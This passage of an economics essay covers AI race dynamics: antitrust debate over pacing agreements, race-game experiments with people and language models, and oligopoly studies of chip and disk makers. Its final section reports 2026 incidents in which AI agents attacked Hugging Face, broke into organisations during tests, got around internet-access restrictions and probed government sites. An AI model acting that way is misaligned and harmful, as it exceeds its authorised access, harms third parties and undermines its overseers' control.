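The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. In September, Amodei called for pacing and asked for a waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits on speed (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

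Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who now helps lead the task force, suspects the companies want protection from newcomers. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to a few companies with similar commercial interests writing the rules behind a waiver, The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, has called the request a pretext for a cartel.

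Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, which reports Sacks's remark, also gives the opposing view of David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division. He argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output and that existing law protects it. Gan's model partly supports the claim about output. Under the common rule, labs would devote about 95 percent of their computing power to customers instead of 45 percent, so people could use more AI at any given level of capability. But they would wait longer for better models, and Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall.

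The dispute is partly about what the labs need permission for. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. According to Mondaq, a 2014 government policy already lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs would have been safer proposing common safety procedures and treating any delay as a side effect. In Gan's model, though, labs have as much reason to race as before if the safety measures let each lab choose its own speed.

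Having fewer labs might make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues favoured mergers for that reason, and Gan finds less danger with two labs than with three, although he doesn't recommend merging them. A merger would probably also raise prices for customers. In the earlier example of labs that build capacity without seeing each other's plans, going from three labs to two would raise the price from 5.25 to 6. In Gan's model, a common rule reduces danger much further and keeps all three labs, but it has to bind them all. If a legislature or regulator set the rule, the labs wouldn't have to negotiate it among themselves, which would answer part of Gomez's objection.

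Rivals can also lose some of their independence without merging. Jing, who worked on the FTC's investigation of the AI industry, worries about deals such as SpaceX's $45 billion contract to supply Anthropic with computing power. SpaceX might compete less hard with its own models if it earns more when Anthropic does well. It could also learn about Anthropic's training schedule and gain power over Anthropic by controlling the chips Anthropic uses.

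Some of these effects could improve safety. If SpaceX expected to collect 1 of the 3 that Anthropic would gain from winning the prize, beating Anthropic would be worth only 2 to SpaceX, so it would have less reason to hurry. SpaceX might also be able to tell from Anthropic's training schedule whether Anthropic was slowing down, and pacing requires that kind of information. But Anthropic would learn nothing comparable about SpaceX, and it would have to trust a competitor with the chips it depends on.

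## How well do the models fit experiments and real industries?

Most of the numbers in AI race models are assumptions. Researchers have begun to test some of the reasoning behind the models by having people, and then language models, play a simple race. Economists have estimated dynamic oligopoly models for older industries, such as computer chips and hard disks, where they could observe much more of what firms did.

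### A race in which firms copy success

The experiments grew out of an evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Each firm follows a simple strategy rather than working out an equilibrium. It tends to copy firms that earn more, and occasionally switches strategies at random. A firm that takes precautions needs a fixed number of rounds to finish the race. A firm that ignores them works s times as fast and saves their cost, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Firms earn a little each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Firms that tie share it.

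In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income earned along the way. Two unsafe firms reach the prize and split it s times as fast as two safe firms, but each unsafe firm keeps its share only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. Firms therefore earn more per round if all are safe when 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s.

Safety spreads only under a stricter condition, because an unsafe firm that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose two safe firms that meet each earn 1 per round. A firm that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival expects to earn (1 + 0)/2 if it is safe and (2s + s)(1 − p)/2 if it is unsafe. Being safe is better only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

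If unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, the two cutoffs are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, the firms would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race helps only in this range. Below it, firms gain from taking risks, and above it, they are careful anyway. But the study measures social welfare as the firms' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public.

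In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. Safe firms then usually take over, sometimes even when all the firms would earn more by taking risks.

### Playing for two pounds

Elias Fernández Domingos and Han turned this model into a game for people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The table shows what a player earned in a round.

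| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20 percent chance of ending. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2. If the players were level, they split the prize.

A winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. Players that tied faced the same kind of risk, but a player that lost the race faced none.

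The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The equilibria change if players can also copy their rival's last move. In the groups with 10 and 60 percent risk, the players race unsafely in every equilibrium. In the 90 percent group, the only equilibrium is for each player to start safe and then copy the other, so both stay safe. Playing safe regardless of what the rival does is never an equilibrium, because the rival could play unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win a nine-round race with a risk of only 10 percent, even in the 90 percent group.

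The equilibrium at 90 percent depends on losing being better than drawing in some cases. Against a rival that always plays unsafe, a player that starts safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind, avoids the risk and keeps about 16.6 points on average. A player that matches the rival from the start ties and expects only 6.8. Finishing second would not protect a player in a race where a disaster harms everyone.

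### What players did when they fell behind

People's behaviour was much less sensitive to risk than the theory predicts. The predictions in the table come from the evolutionary model with strong imitation, as reconstructed in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). The observed figures cover the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Predicted share of unsafe choices | Observed share |
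|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 99% | 64% |
| **60%** | 98% | 56% |
| **90%** | 2% | 56% |

The evolutionary model fits the results better if it assumes that players imitate success only weakly and often switch strategies at random. But those assumptions push its predictions towards an even mix of strategies at every level of risk, so the better fit is little evidence that players reasoned as the theory assumes.

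Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. A separate test of willingness to gamble didn't predict players' choices either. The researchers later added the 10 percent group, which did play unsafe more often. However, they recruited the groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

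The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of playing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had played unsafe in the previous round. A player who would otherwise play unsafe half the time would then do so about 70 percent of the time. This looks more like the punishment rule in the repeated game of racing and pacing than like a Markov strategy. But the analysis doesn't control for the risk each player had already built up, which is part of the state, so it can't clearly distinguish the two.

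The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were further behind were more likely to play unsafe. In one version of the analysis, the p-value was 0.048, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect. In another, which left out players' first moves, the p-value was 0.113. The estimates show the opposite pattern after a player's own unsafe move, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

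The researchers also looked for this effect only after their planned tests had found nothing. The result justifies a new experiment on falling behind, but models of AI labs shouldn't yet assume that trailing labs are reckless.

### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was closest to the human rate of 56 percent.

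People and language models can behave differently even when their average choices are similar. In a statistical model that predicts each choice from five facts about the race, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people but 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied more than most of the language models did.

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk. It played unsafe almost every time when the risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, and its average implies that it also played safe nearly every time at 60 percent. Two players that always play safe can expect 59 points each, while two that always play unsafe at 60 percent risk can expect about 27 each. But a model playing against its own copy faces a rival that tends to make the same choice, which two competing labs cannot count on.

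Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

A correct-looking move also doesn't show that a model understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its behaviour depended partly on which letter meant safe.

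In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. The payoffs in each round changed with the number of players, so these figures don't show whether more rivals make a race more dangerous.

These larger races also show why the effect of falling behind is hard to measure. Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent when leading. Under the most risk-seeking instructions, it played unsafe 50 percent of the time in last place and 63 percent when leading. The leaders may have been ahead because they had already played unsafe more often, so their position may not have caused their behaviour.

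### What small stakes can show

Researchers set the payoffs in an experiment, so they can calculate the exact equilibrium and compare it with what people do, which nobody can do for AI labs. In these experiments, people don't automatically find the equilibrium of even a simple race, and they respond strongly to what a rival has just done.

It is much less clear whether an AI lab would behave the same way. A lab has investors, lawyers and analysts, and more time to think than the two minutes participants had for each decision. It also stands to lose far more than the participants' £2, which could make its managers more careful or more determined to win.

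The human experiment can't show whether competition made participants more reckless, because everyone had a rival. The researchers would need a comparison group whose members developed alone. To test Fudenberg and Koh's explanation of restraint, they would need a setback that hits both players, and to test the predictions about monitoring, they would need a delay before players see each other's moves.

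### Did AMD make Intel innovate more?

In real industries, unlike in experiments, the stakes are genuine, but economists have to infer much of what determines firms' choices. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) inferred these factors for Intel and AMD, which together sold 95 percent of the processors in personal computers.

The data cover prices, sales, production costs, research spending and processor speed over 48 quarters, from 1993 to 2004. The model follows Ericson and Pakes but accounts for the durability of processors. Customers can keep an old processor and wait, so each firm competes both with its rival and with every processor already in use.

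Goettler and Gordon couldn't directly observe how productive each firm's research was or how much customers valued speed. To estimate seven such unknowns, they chose trial values, solved for a Markov-perfect equilibrium and simulated the industry thousands of times. They looked for the values whose simulations most closely matched 15 features of the real data, such as average prices and how fast each firm improved its products.

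They then removed AMD from the estimated model. The money amounts below, apart from the price, are discounted totals over time.

| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Improvements of 20 percent in the best processor, per quarter** | 0.599 | 0.624 |
| **Average price** | $194 | $297 |
| **Customers' gains** | $2,978 billion | $2,857 billion |
| **Firms' profits** | $408 billion | $567 billion |

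Without AMD, Intel would have innovated about 4 percent faster, but higher prices would have left customers $12 billion a year worse off. Once most people own a computer, a monopolist can keep selling processors only by making new ones good enough to replace the old. It also earns more on each replacement than it would with a competitor, so it has more reason to develop one.

This result may not carry over to AI. Goettler and Gordon found that a monopoly would innovate more slowly if enough new customers kept arriving, because replacements would then matter less. Customers usually pay for AI as they use it, so last year's sales don't compete with this year's model in the same way. Downloaded models are more like old processors, because people can keep using them.

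The findings on imitation are more relevant. In the estimated model, a firm that is behind innovates more easily because it can learn from the leader. This fits the industry, since Intel and AMD licensed much of each other's technology. Goettler and Gordon also solved a version with two equally strong firms and no such learning. In that version, a firm that fell seven steps behind, with processors about 3.6 times slower, gave up on research, and the leader then slowed its own. When firms could learn from each other, they alternated in the lead. The result without learning resembles Harris and Vickers's discouraged follower, while the result with learning is closer to the frequent lead changes in AI so far.

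Goettler and Gordon never observed this market with one firm or with three, so their estimate for a monopoly depends on the model being right about how Intel would behave alone. A statistical test rejected the model as an exact description of the data. They also assumed, when estimating the model, that it has only one equilibrium.

### From a dozen disk makers to three

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017) uses data on hard disk manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to study why established firms are often slower than newcomers to adopt a new technology. Established firms have a reason to move early, to preempt newcomers, but also a reason to wait, because a new product takes sales from their old one.

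A dynamic model can separate these motives by removing one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newcomers launch a new kind of disk after two years and established firms after six. If established firms launched after four years in a version of the model where the new disk took no sales from the old one, lost sales would explain half of the original four-year gap.

A draft of the paper, Igami (2013), attributed at least 51 percent of the innovation gap between established firms and newcomers to the sales that new products would take from established firms' older ones. Established firms delayed even though they could innovate much more cheaply than newcomers and had strong reasons to preempt them. An AI lab with a profitable older model might delay releasing a new one for the same reason, although a lab that can run both on the same chips has less to lose.

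Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied the same industry from 1996 to 2016, when the number of global firms fell from a dozen to three. Their model includes mergers, research, entry and exit. In each period, only one randomly chosen firm may act, which makes the model easier to solve because firms never choose at the same time.

They found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation. Beyond a certain number of firms, adding another makes little difference to how much they innovate, though the pattern varied over time and with firms' productivity. Allowing mergers reduces competition afterwards, but according to Igami (2019) it also gives firms more reason to enter and invest in research now, because they expect to be able to sell themselves later, much like the failed AI lab that could still sell its team.

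According to Igami's summary of the paper, the usual practice of blocking mergers once three or fewer firms remain is about right for this industry. In an earlier draft, Igami and Uetake (2016) recommended blocking them at five or fewer. The recommendation changed noticeably even though the industry and basic approach stayed the same, so an estimate of the right number of AI labs would deserve at least as much caution.

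### Why these industries say little about a shared disaster

The models of the processor and hard disk industries don't include a shared hazard, meaning a risk that one careless firm could end the profits of all the others. No firm in these industries posed such a risk. A faulty processor or hard disk hurts its maker and its customers, and it may even help the maker's rivals. Data from these industries therefore couldn't have been used to estimate a shared hazard.

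More data on AI labs wouldn't solve this problem, because the disaster in the models hasn't happened. Five years without a disaster would do little to show whether the hazard was 3 percent or 12 percent a year, since the chance of getting through them would be 86 percent at the lower rate and 55 percent at the higher.

Labs' behaviour could at best reveal what they believe about the danger. In the earlier example of racing and pacing, racing is an equilibrium at any hazard up to 10 percent a year, so an economist who saw both labs racing couldn't tell whether they believed the hazard was 1 percent or 9 percent. The economist would need to know how much each lab gains from its own progress and how fast safety advances to infer even the upper limit of 10 percent.

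### What an estimate for AI labs would need

The table compares the information Goettler and Gordon had with what outsiders can learn about AI labs.

| | Intel and AMD | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Speed tests of products on sale | Tests of released models, but little on internal ones |
| **Costs** | Analysts' estimates of production costs, and research spending from annual reports | Some total spending, but rarely the cost of a particular model |
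| **Capacity** | Not part of the model | Announced deals and data centres, but not how labs divide their chips |
| **Beliefs about rivals** | Assumed to be correct | Mostly unknown |
| **Beliefs about danger** | Not needed | Public statements |

Missing any one of these could lead to the wrong conclusion. For example, two labs might appear level when one has a much better unreleased model. If that lab slows down, an economist who sees only public models might conclude that it fears a disaster, when it actually feels safe in its lead. Embedded evaluators could see the unreleased model, but they would need permission to share what they learned.

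Similarly, a lab's total spending doesn't show whether it is buying more chips to speed up capability research, do more safety work or serve customers better. These uses have very different effects in the models.

Researchers also have less history to work with for frontier AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four years ago, while the data on processors cover twelve years. Ryan could compare many regional cement markets, but the leading AI labs compete largely in a single market. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, notes that data on a technology's risks and gains are usually scarce early in its development, when governments must decide whether to regulate it.

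Economists could still estimate parts of a model. For example, they might use data on prices and usage to estimate how readily customers switch when a rival's AI improves. These estimates would help replace some of the assumed numbers in models of market share and profit, but they wouldn't reveal the hazard or what labs expect their rivals to do.

### Did the labs slow down together in 2026?

Several labs held back work in 2026, which offers a rough check on the theory of pacing. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Less than a week later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

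Anthropic also held back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it described halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. But it had its own reason to do so. According to the Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI went further in September. It stopped a training run after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal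 tests.

Rivals didn't visibly follow. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google). Neither launch shows how fast the company was training at the time, because both had developed their models earlier. Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down (ETV Bharat).

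These pauses show that a lab will sometimes accept a delay in a close race. They are weak evidence for pacing, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped after problems with their own systems and might have done so without any rival. Their behaviour is closer to Choi and colleagues' model, where firms withdraw systems that prove unsafe. Better evidence would be a lab that had no incident of its own but slowed down soon after a rival slowed down, and sped up again if the rival resumed.

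Anthropic's rules are another departure from the theory. In February 2026, the company dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is moderate, a leader is more willing to wait if its lead is small. Anthropic's rule is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' static model, where a large lead allows the leader to be careful.

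By December 2026, the White House accord still had not set a common pace, so outside observers had no agreed benchmark for judging whether a lab was holding back.
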